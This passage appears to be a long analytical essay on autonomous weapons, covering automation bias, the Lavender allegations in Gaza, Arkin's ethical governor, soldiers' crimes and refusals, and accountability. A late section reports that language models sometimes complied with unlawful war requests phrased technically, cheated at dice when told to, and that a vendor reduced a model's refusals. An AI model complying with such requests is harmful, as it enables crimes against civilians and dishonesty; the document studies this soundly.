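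Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. They treat this as a sign of distrust, but it is weak evidence. The total number of rounds they counted is about what one would expect if they had included every easier round with AI advice, and in many of those rounds the participant would already have agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

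People may defer to machines less on moral questions than on questions about what they see. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on ethical decisions in the military, no participant advised by a robot mentioned following it blindly. Several wrote that a computer could not understand morality. But these are the participants' own explanations, and advice can sway people without their noticing.

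Military training does not remove automation bias, since the Patriot crews of 2003 were trained soldiers and still trusted a wrong classification. But the rates from these experiments probably do not apply to a real targeting cell. The cadets were not exhausted and had no superior waiting for an answer, so real reviewers might defer to the system more often. Experienced analysts with several sources of intelligence might defer less often. None of these experiments tested serving officers who had worked with the same system for months and had seldom seen it fail.

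### People and machines together and apart

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 to test whether people and AI do better together than either does alone, as they should if a reviewer and a machine each catch some of the other's mistakes. Results were expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

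People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds in photographs with 81 per cent accuracy and the AI with 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. The AI also scored 73 per cent at spotting fake hotel reviews, but people scored 55 per cent, and the combination reached 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. In more than 95 per cent of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision, as the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon does.

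In October 2026 the same researchers published a follow-up on generative AI, which produces text and images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). It drew on 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second result uses only 171 of the 1,955 measurements, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents carried out the review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Even so, the two reviews agree, so the pattern is probably not limited to older systems.

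These results give supporters of autonomous weapons an argument, because requiring approval may lower accuracy if a recogniser is more accurate than the analyst who approves its targets. But accuracy counts all mistakes equally, and attacking a family is worse than passing over a fighter. An analyst who rejects ten correct targets and five wrong ones lowers accuracy but prevents five wrongful attacks. The AI's advantage may also disappear in conditions unlike those of the experiment, which is when a competent reviewer is most needed.

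### Lavender

The best-known allegation that human approval became a formality in war concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza. On 3 April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham. According to Common Dreams, he had spoken to six Israeli intelligence officers who were involved first-hand in using AI to select targets for assassination. The Guardian published a similar report, but +972 had shared its accounts with the newspaper, according to Fortune (2024), so the two reports do not independently confirm each other.

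Lavender reportedly marked people as suspected militants, while another system, the Gospel, marked buildings. According to UPI, the Guardian reported that Israel had used an AI database to identify 37,000 alleged Hamas targets. An excerpt from Abraham's article in Longreads (2024) says that early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to examine the software's reasons or the underlying intelligence. One source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The army reportedly allowed this although it knew that the system made errors in about 10 per cent of cases and occasionally marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group.

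If both figures are right and apply to the same list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. That is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, because the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list. One officer could have gone through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, at 20 seconds each, but would have needed roughly 20 years at an hour each.

The reported check, confirming that a target was male, would have missed most errors however long it took. It could catch a mistake only when the software had marked a woman, not when it had marked a man who merely shared a fighter's name or had once lent him a phone. An hour spent reviewing the underlying intelligence might have caught those errors.

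The Israeli military rejects this account. In a response to the Guardian, the IDF said it strikes only military targets and operatives and follows the rules of proportionality and precaution. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, as quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). The Washington Times (2024) reported that the IDF also denied using AI to identify or predict who is a terrorist, and said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful.

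The two sides disagree more about how officers used the software than about the software itself. A database of suspected militants works as a target list if officers treat an entry as sufficient reason to attack. Officers under pressure may not have obeyed an order to verify each target, and one source's estimate of 20 seconds may not apply to the rest of the army.

Later assessments have not settled the matter. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argued that the evidence pointed to more concern with speed than with accuracy. It also warned that outsiders could not fully verify the reports without access to the systems.

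In their 2026 paper on the cadets, Kahn and colleagues wrote that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post article by Elizabeth Dwoskin, they attribute the problem to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. The claim is only a brief note in a paper about something else, but if it is right, the main weakness was the rule commanders set rather than the reviewers' inattention. A commander who accepts a list with 10 per cent errors has decided in advance to tolerate them, and officers who apply the rule faithfully will let them through. The Israeli military's records of review times, rejected targets and the reasons for rejection would show which account is closer to the truth.

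### What a review is worth

The value of a review depends on how many errors it catches and how many correct targets it rejects. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the errors leaves 20, and one who catches 10 per cent leaves 90. A reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch all 100 errors but would be useless, because they would also reject all 900 correct targets.

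| Reviewer | Wrong targets approved | Correct targets rejected | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Careful: catches 80% of errors, rejects 5% of correct targets | 20 | 45 | 2.3% |
| Distrustful: catches 80% of errors, rejects 40% of correct targets | 20 | 360 | 3.6% |
| Hurried: catches 10% of errors, rejects 1% of correct targets | 90 | 9 | 9.2% |
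| Random: rejects one recommendation in ten without looking | 90 | 90 | 10% |

The random reviewer, who looks at nothing, catches as many errors as the hurried one. An army therefore cannot show that its review worked just by reporting that officers rejected 100 of 1,000 targets. It would also have to show that the rejected targets were wrong more often than the approved ones.

The value of a review also depends on how bad a wrong attack is compared with a missed target. The careful reviewer prevents 80 wrong attacks but causes 45 missed targets. That is worthwhile if a wrong attack is at least 0.56 times as bad as a missed target (45 divided by 80), and hardly anyone would dispute that it is. For the distrustful reviewer, a wrong attack must be at least 4.5 times as bad, and for the random one at least nine times. Missing a target matters much more if he is about to fire a rocket than if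 analysts can find him again next week. The calculation leaves out the time the review takes.

Better software can hide the fact that human review is getting worse. Suppose engineers improve the program until only 20 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, while the reviewer relaxes and catches only 10 per cent of them. Eighteen wrong targets get through, fewer than the 20 that a careful reviewer let through with the old software, so nobody sees a problem. Then the fighting moves to an unfamiliar town, and 300 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. The relaxed reviewer approves 270 of them. A reviewer who still caught 80 per cent would have approved 60.

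### When review works

The two reviews by Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest giving people the decisions they make well. The bird experiment shows that a person who is better at a task than a machine can improve on its answer. Dividing the work may also help. For example, software could check whether friendly aircraft are near while a person judges whether the people in a video are fighters. In the 2026 review, combinations that divided the work did better, relative to the stronger partner alone, than those that didn't. That comparison was exploratory, and the 2024 review found only three experiments that had assigned separate parts of a task beforehand, too few to show a clear benefit.

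Reviewers also need something to check the machine's answer against. In Holbrook's experiments, participants had to rely on their memory of a symbol that had disappeared. When a random adviser disagreed with them, they gave way about six times in ten. In the easier rounds of the aircraft task, participants could compare the aircraft with a guide, and both cadets and civilians followed wrong advice much less often. The figures are not directly comparable, because the aircraft study seems to have included rounds in which participants had already made the same mistake as the AI. The tasks and participants also differed, so the comparison only suggests that being able to check the answer explains the difference.

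Holbrook and colleagues suggest having people think through a decision before they see the machine's recommendation, or showing the recommendation only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust when people planned healthy meals. But in their own study, participants had to answer before the robot did, and most still changed their answers when it disagreed. A first opinion gives reviewers something to compare with the machine's answer, but it does not help them decide which is right.

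The evidence is mixed on whether explanations from AI help people make better decisions. The 2024 review found that showing people the AI's reasons or its level of confidence made no significant difference to performance. In the 2026 review, people improved more with AI that gave explanations, though other features of those experiments might account for this. An explanation helps a targeting officer if it points to something the officer can verify, such as the time and place of an intercepted call, but a fluent summary of the software's reasoning may only make a wrong target seem convincing.

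The West Point results are the best evidence for training, but nobody randomly assigned cadets and civilians to their education. Training should at least cover when a system fails and how often. Written warnings alone may do little. When Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023, it sent out software with more prominent alerts and a short text that drivers could ignore. US regulators opened a new investigation four months later.

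Meaningful human control also requires time and the power to refuse, which are harder to study. None of these experiments gave participants a quota of targets to fill or a superior who resented refusals.

### Improve the review or stop relying on it

Some researchers conclude that armed forces should improve human review. In their 2024 study, Kahn and colleagues call automation bias a tractable problem and recommend qualification standards for users, consistent design, and regular reviews of an organisation's rules. Holbrook and colleagues doubt that better AI would be enough by itself. They argue that some decisions require understanding the whole situation, and that developers cannot reliably measure accuracy if, for example, an army assumes that everyone it kills was a combatant.

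Others conclude that when approval is a formality, officials should assess the weapon as if nobody approved its targets. This would matter in the United States, where the 2023 directive exempts a weapon from senior review if a person approves each target, even if that person catches almost no errors. Operators would also be harder to blame for errors they had no real chance to catch.

People who agree that a particular human review is worthless may still disagree about what to do next. A supporter of autonomy can argue for removing the reviewer, who slows decisions and prevents few mistakes, while a critic can argue for restricting the weapon, because the reviewer was supposed to make it safe and does not. The choice then depends on how often the software errs and how much damage the weapon can do.

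Armed forces could test how well a particular review works by planting errors among the recommendations in an exercise. If reviewers caught 40 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate would probably lie between 67 and 89 per cent, and approval would deserve some credit as a safeguard. If they caught five, it would deserve very little. The exercise would also have to count the correct targets that reviewers rejected and reproduce the workload of a real campaign, because officers who catch errors on a quiet morning may miss them at the end of a twelve-hour shift.

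## Whether autonomous weapons would commit fewer deliberate crimes

A careful reviewer can stop a mistaken attack on civilians, but won't stop an attack that the reviewer wants to happen. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians, prisoners or wounded enemies on purpose, which is a crime under the law of war. Some roboticists and lawyers argue that autonomous weapons would commit fewer of these crimes, because machines do not feel fear or anger.

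### Arkin's argument

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the best-known version of this argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He notes that soldiers have long committed atrocities, even after training in the law of war. He traces many of these atrocities to fear, anger, frustration, the desire to avenge dead comrades and the instinct for self-preservation. Engineers can build a machine without these motives. Arkin argues that if it could also recognise civilians and follow rules taken from the law of war, it would behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly. He assumes that wars will continue and that armed forces will use autonomous weapons in them despite any objections.

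The argument depends most on the point about self-preservation. A soldier who waits to see whether an approaching man is armed may die if he is. An army can accept the loss of a robot, so the robot can hold fire until it has better evidence. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, go further and say that a robot must put civilian lives above its own existence, though they admit that nothing guarantees designers will build it that way. The Patriot's broad criteria for self-defence led it to classify the British Tornado as a threat, even though its software had no fear of death. Commanders may want the same criteria for any machine that is expensive or that an enemy could capture and study.

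Arkin also suggests that robots working alongside soldiers could record and report crimes, and that their presence alone might deter some. Cameras can do the same, so this benefit does not depend on autonomous weapons.

Arkin makes clear that the argument depends on solving several "daunting problems" that his research had not solved, including how to turn treaties into rules a machine can apply in real time and how to tell combatants from noncombatants. Without a solution to the second problem, the absence of bad motives achieves little, because a machine will still kill civilians if it has misidentified them as combatants.

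### The survey of American troops in Iraq

For evidence about soldiers, Arkin relies mainly on a survey by a US Army mental health team. Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, reported that the team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq between August and October 2006. It was the first of these surveys to ask about ethics. About 10 per cent of the troops said they had hit or kicked a noncombatant, or damaged Iraqi property, when it was not necessary. Those who were very angry, had seen heavy combat or showed signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Arkin lists further results:

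| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

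Well over a third also thought the military should allow torture to save a comrade's life or to get important information about insurgents.

These answers are disturbing, but they do not measure how often soldiers commit murder. The published questions about the troops' own conduct covered insults, property damage and blows, not killing. Even in an anonymous survey, some respondents may have hidden what they had done, and others may have tried to sound tougher than they were. A soldier who says he would not report a killing might still report one he saw. The link with anger is also hard to interpret, because heavy fighting could cause both the anger and the misconduct.

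Published accounts of the survey do not fully agree. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported that fewer than half of the troops would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian. For killings, Arkin's figure implies that up to 55 per cent would do so, but *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives 44 per cent for the same survey. It also reports that 13 per cent of soldiers had damaged property needlessly, which is hard to reconcile with the Army's figure of about 10 per cent for damage and violence together.

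Warner and colleagues also tested whether training could improve soldiers' conduct. When a 2007 survey found about as much misconduct as the year before, an American general in Iraq ordered ethics training for everyone under his command. Officers and sergeants taught their own subordinates in small-group sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, using scenes from war films such as *Platoon* to start discussions. The researchers compared 397 soldiers from one brigade who had answered the survey before the training with 421 who answered about three months after it. The share who said they had damaged property needlessly fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent.

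Some of the improvement may reflect a change in soldiers' answers rather than their conduct, since the training taught them which answers their commanders wanted. There was no untrained group for comparison, and the fighting may have changed between the surveys. Even so, a drop of that size after about an hour of discussion suggests that soldiers' misconduct depends a great deal on leadership. This weakens Arkin's conclusion that it is unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the law of war amid the horror of battle.

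The strongest predictor of misconduct in Warner's study was how often and how intensely a soldier had fought. Post-traumatic stress disorder did not predict it once the researchers had accounted for combat. Autonomous weapons might therefore reduce soldiers' crimes by sparing them some of the heaviest fighting, even if the weapons had no ethical rules. This advantage is different from the one Arkin stresses, and remotely piloted weapons could share it.

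### The ethical governor

Arkin's laboratory at Georgia Tech designed software to put the idea into practice and called it an ethical governor, after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. Another program in the weapon proposes an attack, and the governor blocks the attack unless it meets legal and ethical conditions written into its code.

The governor takes in the proposed attack, information from the weapon's sensors, maps and mission data, and any outside intelligence. The sensor software must supply a label for the target, such as "combatant", and a number for how certain the label is. The governor turns all this into simple statements, for example that the target is inside the area assigned for attacks or that it is near a hospital. It then applies its rules in order:

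1. If the certainty is below a threshold that planners set for the mission, the weapon does not fire. It may move to get a better view.
2. If the attack breaks any prohibition, the weapon does not fire. Prohibitions come from the law of war, which the governor stores permanently, and from the rules for the current mission.
3. If no obligation calls for an attack, the weapon does not fire. An obligation is a mission rule such as "engage enemy convoys".
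4. If the expected civilian harm is too great for a target of that importance, the weapon does not fire.

The permission rule therefore combines four conditions:

fire only if *c* ≥ *τ*, *F* = 0, *O* ≥ 1 and *H* ≤ *L*(*m*)

Here *c* is the certainty, *τ* is the threshold, *F* is the number of prohibitions the attack would break, *O* is the number of obligations that apply, *H* is the expected civilian harm, and *L*(*m*) is the most harm allowed for a target of military importance *m*. A single broken prohibition rules out an attack, however many obligations require it. The third condition is stricter than the law, which permits soldiers to attack a lawful target but does not require them to.

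The software starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries different release points. It discards any that would break a prohibition, such as one whose blast would reach a hospital, and picks the one it estimates would cause the least civilian harm. If that harm is still too great, it tries a less powerful weapon. If no weapon is left, it blocks the attack.

Planners rate a target's importance from 1 to 5. In the prototype, an attack on a level 1 target must cause no collateral damage, level 2 allows low damage, levels 3 and 4 medium, and level 5 high. The laboratory described these values as purely hypothetical. Someone must still decide how many deaths count as "medium" and how important each target is. A commander who rates every target at 5 removes most of the restraint, even though the law of war has no category of target that justifies unlimited civilian deaths.

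An operator can override the governor's decision to allow or forbid an attack. One person can stop an attack at once, without giving a reason. Forcing a forbidden attack takes two authorised people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The software first shows the operator every rule the attack would break, and the operator must tick off each one. It then notifies higher authorities and lawyers, including international ones. Arkin told the technology writer Hyman that he hoped messages to military lawyers would discourage soldiers from illegal attacks. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wise to leave out the power to force an attack, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

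### What the demonstrations tested

The laboratory demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone. The researchers programmed the drone to attack every enemy it identified so that the governor would have something to block.

In one scenario, the drone found enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. The researchers based it on a 2006 case in Afghanistan in which the US military decided not to bomb a gathering of Taliban. The governor blocked the attack because a rule forbade attacks near cultural landmarks. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi. It allowed the attack because the rules accepted limited civilian harm for a target of that importance.

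These demonstrations show that the software applied its rules correctly to the facts it was given. They did not test whether a real drone could recognize those facts accurately, which is the step most likely to fail in unfamiliar conditions. No enemy tried to exploit the rules, although fighters who knew about the cemetery rule could gather in cemeteries. Nobody compared the governor with soldiers facing the same situations, so the demonstrations provide no evidence that it would commit fewer crimes.

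Arkin and colleagues also tested a companion program that tells operators about their legal duties before a mission. One scenario came from a video in which an American Apache helicopter fired on three insurgents planting a bomb, killing two and wounding the third. The pilot was then told to kill the wounded man. The program displayed the relevant rules on prisoners and the wounded, but the only user in the test was an experimenter playing a novice, so the test could not show whether a pilot who had read the rules would have disobeyed.

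### Crimes against orders

How far autonomy would reduce crime depends on who wants the crime to happen. A soldier can kill unlawfully against orders, on the orders of a superior, or as part of a policy set by a government or high command.

Arkin's argument is strongest for crimes that soldiers commit against orders. In 2010 a group of American soldiers in Afghanistan murdered three civilians and staged the scenes to look like combat. Their commanders had not ordered the killings and had nothing to gain from them. An autonomous weapon in the soldiers' place would not have formed such a plan, nor would it take revenge after a roadside bomb.

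But a machine prevents such crimes only if it replaces soldiers in the tasks that give them the opportunity. The soldiers in Afghanistan met their victims while patrolling among villages. Troops also rob, rape and torture people while searching houses and guarding prisoners, which a loitering munition cannot do. An army could therefore use thousands of autonomous weapons against radars and tanks without much reducing these crimes.

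A soldier who wants revenge could also send an autonomous weapon to a village and let it attack anything that moves, if he can choose the area and the types of target. Arkin's two-person rule would make this harder because the soldier would need an accomplice, and the log would record what he did. But these safeguards guard against the person, and would be just as useful on a weapon with no autonomy.

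### Crimes under orders

Philosophers and lawyers who oppose autonomous weapons often reply that people can refuse an unlawful order. Heller quotes Duncan Purves and his co-authors, who argue that a machine without moral judgment "cannot resist an immoral order in the way that a human soldier might". Soldiers have both refused and obeyed such orders, sometimes on the same day.

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. The US Army counted 347 dead, and the Vietnamese memorial lists 504. Paul Meadlo, a private, shot groups of villagers on the orders of Lieutenant William Calley. Robert Maples, a machine-gunner, refused Calley's order to fire on people in a ditch, but this did not save them because other soldiers were willing to shoot them. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between American soldiers and a group of villagers,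 told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked, and arranged for other helicopters to take the villagers to safety. He then reported the killing, and commanders ordered the soldiers to stop.

On 29 October 1956, an Israeli border police commander told his officers to shoot anyone who broke a new curfew, although many Arab farm workers were still in the fields and did not know about it. Police at the village of Kafr Qasim killed nearly 50 people on their way home. Officers in other villages had the same order but let most people pass. Each officer controlled what happened in his own village, so his refusal was enough to protect the people there.

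In July 1942, a German police battalion of about 500 men was ordered to kill Jews at Józefów, in occupied Poland, and most of the men obeyed even though refusing was easy. Their commander offered to excuse those who did not feel able to shoot. According to the historian Christopher Browning, only about a dozen accepted at first, and 10 to 20 per cent of the men assigned to the shooting got out of it at some stage. The battalion murdered about 1,500 of the town's Jews that day.

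Autonomy reduces the number of people who have to agree to a deliberate crime. Suppose, with invented figures, that each person has a 5 per cent chance of refusing an order to kill civilians, independently of the others. If the order needs 30 soldiers, the chance that at least one refuses is 79 per cent (1 − 0.95³⁰). If it needs two operators, the chance is about 10 per cent. Real refusals are not independent, since one soldier's example can influence the rest, and one refusal may not stop the killing, as at My Lai. But people who take part, or refuse to, are also witnesses. The American public learned of My Lai because a soldier who had not been there heard about it from men who had, and wrote to Congress.

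Software could keep a more reliable record of an attack than frightened witnesses could, but whether anyone outside the unit sees that record depends on who controls it. An officer planning a massacre would almost certainly switch off any feature that would report it to international lawyers.

### Criminal policy and the attacks in Kherson

When a government or high command wants civilians killed, there may be nobody above the killers to stop them, but senior officers have sometimes refused to take part. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and his army went in under other officers. In August 1991 officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament for the leaders of a coup. The leaders had few other forces they could trust, and the coup collapsed. A leader with enough autonomous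 weapons would depend less on the consent of such officers.

Arkin lists motives for killing civilians that he considers alien to artificial intelligence, including genocidal thinking, profit and the belief that killing will help to win the war. He is right that a machine would not come up with these motives itself, but they are often the motives of leaders. A weapon can carry out a leader's plan without sharing the motive if its target criteria include civilians.

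Human control does not always prevent deliberate crimes. In May 2025 the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported on Russian drone attacks in and around Kherson, a Ukrainian city across the Dnipro river from Russian forces. Since July 2024, operators had used small drones to drop explosives on people who were walking, cycling, driving or waiting for a bus, and had also struck ambulances. The attacks had killed almost 150 civilians and injured hundreds more. The operators could see whom they were attacking on live video from the drones, and some of the footage later appeared on Russian Telegram channels. The commission concluded that the attacks were widespread, systematic and planned, and that they amounted to the crime against humanity of murder. Russia denies that it targets civilians.

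These operators had more control than most soldiers do, in the sense that they had more information and time. They saw individual people, could follow them, and could turn the drone away until the last moment. They were also in little danger from the people they killed, so self-preservation does not explain what they did. Arkin himself cites the historian Joanna Bourke, who wrote that technology lets combatants keep an emotional distance from their victims, a kind of "numbed killing".

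The attacks are strong evidence against the claim that a human operator will protect civilians out of compassion, but they are not evidence that autonomous drones would have done better. The same commanders would have chosen the drones' targets, and software programmed to attack any vehicle on certain roads would have hit the same cars and ambulances. Autonomy might have made the attacks worse, because a pilot can fly only one such drone at a time, while software could control hundreds. But a weapon that could recognise and spare civilians, and that nobody could reprogramme, would not have carried out any of these attacks. No army has such a weapon, and an army that wanted to terrorise a city would have no reason to buy one.

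### Heller's defence of autonomy

Heller thinks critics overrate human self-control and compassion. On self-control, he cites experiments with soldiers and police. Army Rangers and Navy SEALs in an exhausting combat simulation suffered larger mental deficits than alcohol or sedatives produce. In another study, police officers had to decide whether to shoot suspects who were either armed or surrendering. Anxiety nearly doubled their rate of wrong decisions, to almost 20 per cent. He adds that angry people pay less attention to new information, take more risks and tend to blame people unconnected with the cause of their anger.

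Most of this research concerns honest mistakes, such as an anxious officer misreading a surrendering suspect. The evidence on anger is more relevant to crimes, because it helps explain why soldiers who have lost a friend take their anger out on villagers. Heller doubts that training can do much about these problems, and cites military reviews that found no reliable way to rid people of biases. But those reviews covered errors of reasoning. The ethics training in Iraq was meant to change how soldiers treated civilians, and its results were more encouraging.

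Heller also argues that the people who program and activate an autonomous weapon will decide more calmly than soldiers, because they are away from the battlefield and under less time pressure. That may well reduce crimes of panic, but it would not prevent crimes that people plan calmly. The Kherson operators were also away from the infantry front line.

He replies that compassion cannot prevent mistakes, which cause most civilian deaths from fighting, and that it rarely affects a bomber crew or a rocket battery that never sees its victims. Where soldiers do see civilians, he argues, the lives they spare must be weighed against the lives they take. He cites a list of 20 places where armed groups or governments were each deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year, and infers from it that soldiers are far more likely to carry out illegal orders than to disobey them.

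A list of massacres can't show how often people refuse to commit them, because it includes the cases in which people obeyed and leaves out those in which they refused and nobody died. It also leaves out orders that commanders never gave because they expected their troops to refuse. Nobody has counted either kind of case, so the true rate of refusal is unknown. Many of the killers on such a list belonged to militias, so it is weaker evidence about the trained armies most likely to use autonomous weapons.

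Some critics value mercy towards enemy soldiers as well. Alex Leveringhaus, a political philosopher, wants to preserve the freedom not to pull the trigger. Heller answers with a story from the Second World War. British soldiers at Anzio saw a German enjoying the spring weather and scared him off instead of shooting him, and their sergeant complained that the man would now tell his friends where the British trenches were. Heller notes that a fighting enemy is a lawful target and that, judging by figures from Vietnam, nearly 90 per cent of soldiers fire when they are entitled to. Killing the German would not have been a crime, so this disagreement does not affect whether machines would commit fewer crimes.

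Heller's most important claim is that engineers could program a weapon to disobey. Some roboticists believe they could build in the basic rules of war so that no operator or commander could override them. The weapon would then never attack anyone it classified as a civilian, whatever its orders. This is plausible for crimes by junior officers, because a lieutenant like Calley could not rewrite the software. It is much less plausible for crimes by a government, which owns the weapons, employs the programmers and can order an update. The government could even keep the ban on attacking civilians but define every man of military age as a combatant.

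### Whether AI models refuse

Researchers have begun to test whether large language models, which write text and may help to plan attacks, refuse unlawful requests. The recognition software in a drone cannot refuse orders because it cannot understand them.

John Mavi and colleagues tested eight leading language models in 2025 with requests that plainly violated the law of war. Most of the models refused, but some refusals were unclear or inconsistent, and the models were more likely to comply with requests written in technical language or requests for computer code. Harmful requests are harder to recognize when they look ordinary. An officer is more likely to ask for a list of men who visited a certain house than for help with a war crime, and the model may have no way to learn what the list is for.

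In a study that Nils Köbis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, participants earned more money if an agent, either a person or a language model, misreported dice rolls for them. When told openly to cheat, the language models complied far more often than the people did. Explicitly forbidding dishonesty made the models cheat less but did not reliably stop them. Cheating at dice is very different from killing, and developers train models to be much more careful about violence. But the experiment does show that a machine's lack of greed doesn't prevent wrongdoing when the machine follows a greedy person's instructions.

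Armed forces may not want models that refuse requests. EdgeRunner AI, an American company that makes language models for soldiers, reported in 2026 that ordinary models refused to answer many legitimate military questions. It then altered one of its own models to refuse much less often. Its complaint was reasonable, because a soldier may urgently need to know how a bomb works. But the change also shows that a model's refusals last only as long as its owner wants them to. Commanders cannot alter a soldier's conscience in this way, though they can threaten or replace a soldier who refuses.

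### Machines that can only veto

A machine can prevent a crime without having the power to start an attack. *Controlling Humans and Machines* (Smith, 2016) considers systems that restrict force initiated by people. The weapon would fire only if a person decided to fire and the software allowed it.

Simple technical limits on the use of weapons already exist. Launch codes stop most people from firing a nuclear missile, and smart locks stop strangers from using a gun. Smith suggests that geofencing, which disables a device inside a marked area, could prevent attacks on hospitals. Geofencing needs only an accurate map and position, so it avoids the hardest problem with Arkin's governor, which is recognising people. It would not protect civilians outside the marked areas, such as a family in a car.

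Arkin and colleagues propose a milder version for weapons that a person controls directly. If the operator is about to break a rule, the software displays a warning, and the weapon fires only if the operator pulls the trigger a second time. This might give an angry soldier a moment to reconsider. It would not stop a soldier who had already decided to break the rule, though he could no longer claim he did not know it.

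Software with a real veto could stop a soldier who intends a crime, but it would sometimes block lawful shots. Suppose soldiers try to fire 1,000 times, ten of the shots would be crimes, and the software blocks 70 per cent of the crimes and 2 per cent of the lawful shots. It would prevent seven crimes and block about 20 lawful shots. A blocked shot usually means only a delay for a drone crew, but it may mean death for a soldier facing a gunman across a room. Smith sees this as the main practical obstacle, because a system that fails to recognise a threat could leave soldiers unable to defend themselves or others. A veto therefore suits drones, artillery and aircraft better than rifles.

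Armed forces have resisted such limits before. In the early Cold War, the US Air Force's Strategic Air Command generally opposed technical safeguards on nuclear weapons, fearing they would make the weapons harder to use in a war. According to one story, which the Air Force denies, the command set the launch code of its missiles to eight zeros. Smith compares this with driving, where speed limiters and alcohol locks could save many lives, but most cars have neither because people prefer to leave the decision to the driver. He worries that the demand for meaningful human control could strengthen this preference, because people who assume that humans make the best decisions about lethal force may distrust machines that restrain soldiers as much as machines that replace them.

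Compared with Arkin's proposal, a veto keeps the people who might refuse an order and adds a machine that might block a crime. A failure of its recognition software cannot start an attack, although automation bias could make soldiers less careful. The veto would have the same weakness against criminal policy, since a government that wanted to kill civilians could switch it off. But it could prevent some of the crimes that soldiers commit against orders, for which the case for autonomy is strongest, without giving a machine the power to select targets.

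Smith points out that the line between blocking an attack and initiating one can blur. For example, a soldier could hold down a rifle's trigger while sweeping the barrel across a crowd, with the rifle firing only when its software recognises an enemy. The software would then in practice choose who dies, even though the soldier nominally decided to fire and the machine only withheld most of the shots.

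## Who is held responsible for a wrongful killing

If such a rifle killed a bystander, a court would have to decide whether the soldier holding the trigger had done anything wrong, or whether the people who designed, tested or issued the rifle were at fault. Perhaps nobody would be at fault. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about this possibility for more than 20 years, often without saying which kind of responsibility they mean.

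### Blame, punishment, explanation and compensation

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew mistook the hospital for its intended target, a building the Taliban had occupied. People made every decision. The United States accepted some kinds of responsibility for the attack but not others.

Blame is the judgement that someone behaved badly, while criminal liability means that a court can convict and punish someone. The US military disciplined 16 people, so it blamed some of those involved, but nobody faced charges. General Joseph Votel, who headed US Central Command, said that the term "war crime" is typically reserved for intentional acts.

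The duty to explain requires an attacker to tell victims and the public what happened and why. The military published a redacted report of more than 3,000 pages, but Médecins Sans Frontières, the charity that ran the hospital, never got the independent inquiry it asked for. Compensation makes up for part of a loss, and a government can pay it even if no one was at fault. The United States paid about $6,000 for each person killed.

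Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that punishing individuals deters future crimes, gives victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty person condemned, and helps keep people from blaming a whole nation. A government payment does little to provide that satisfaction or prevent that blame, though it may matter more than punishment to a family that has lost its only income.

Causing a death is not enough for a conviction. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) distinguishes causation, a matter of fact, from attribution, a judgement about who ought to answer in law. That judgement depends largely on what the accused knew and wanted. Someone who means to kill civilians acts with intent. Someone who sees a serious risk of killing them and goes ahead anyway is reckless, and someone who should have seen the risk but did not is negligent. No one is at fault for deaths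 that could not reasonably have been foreseen.

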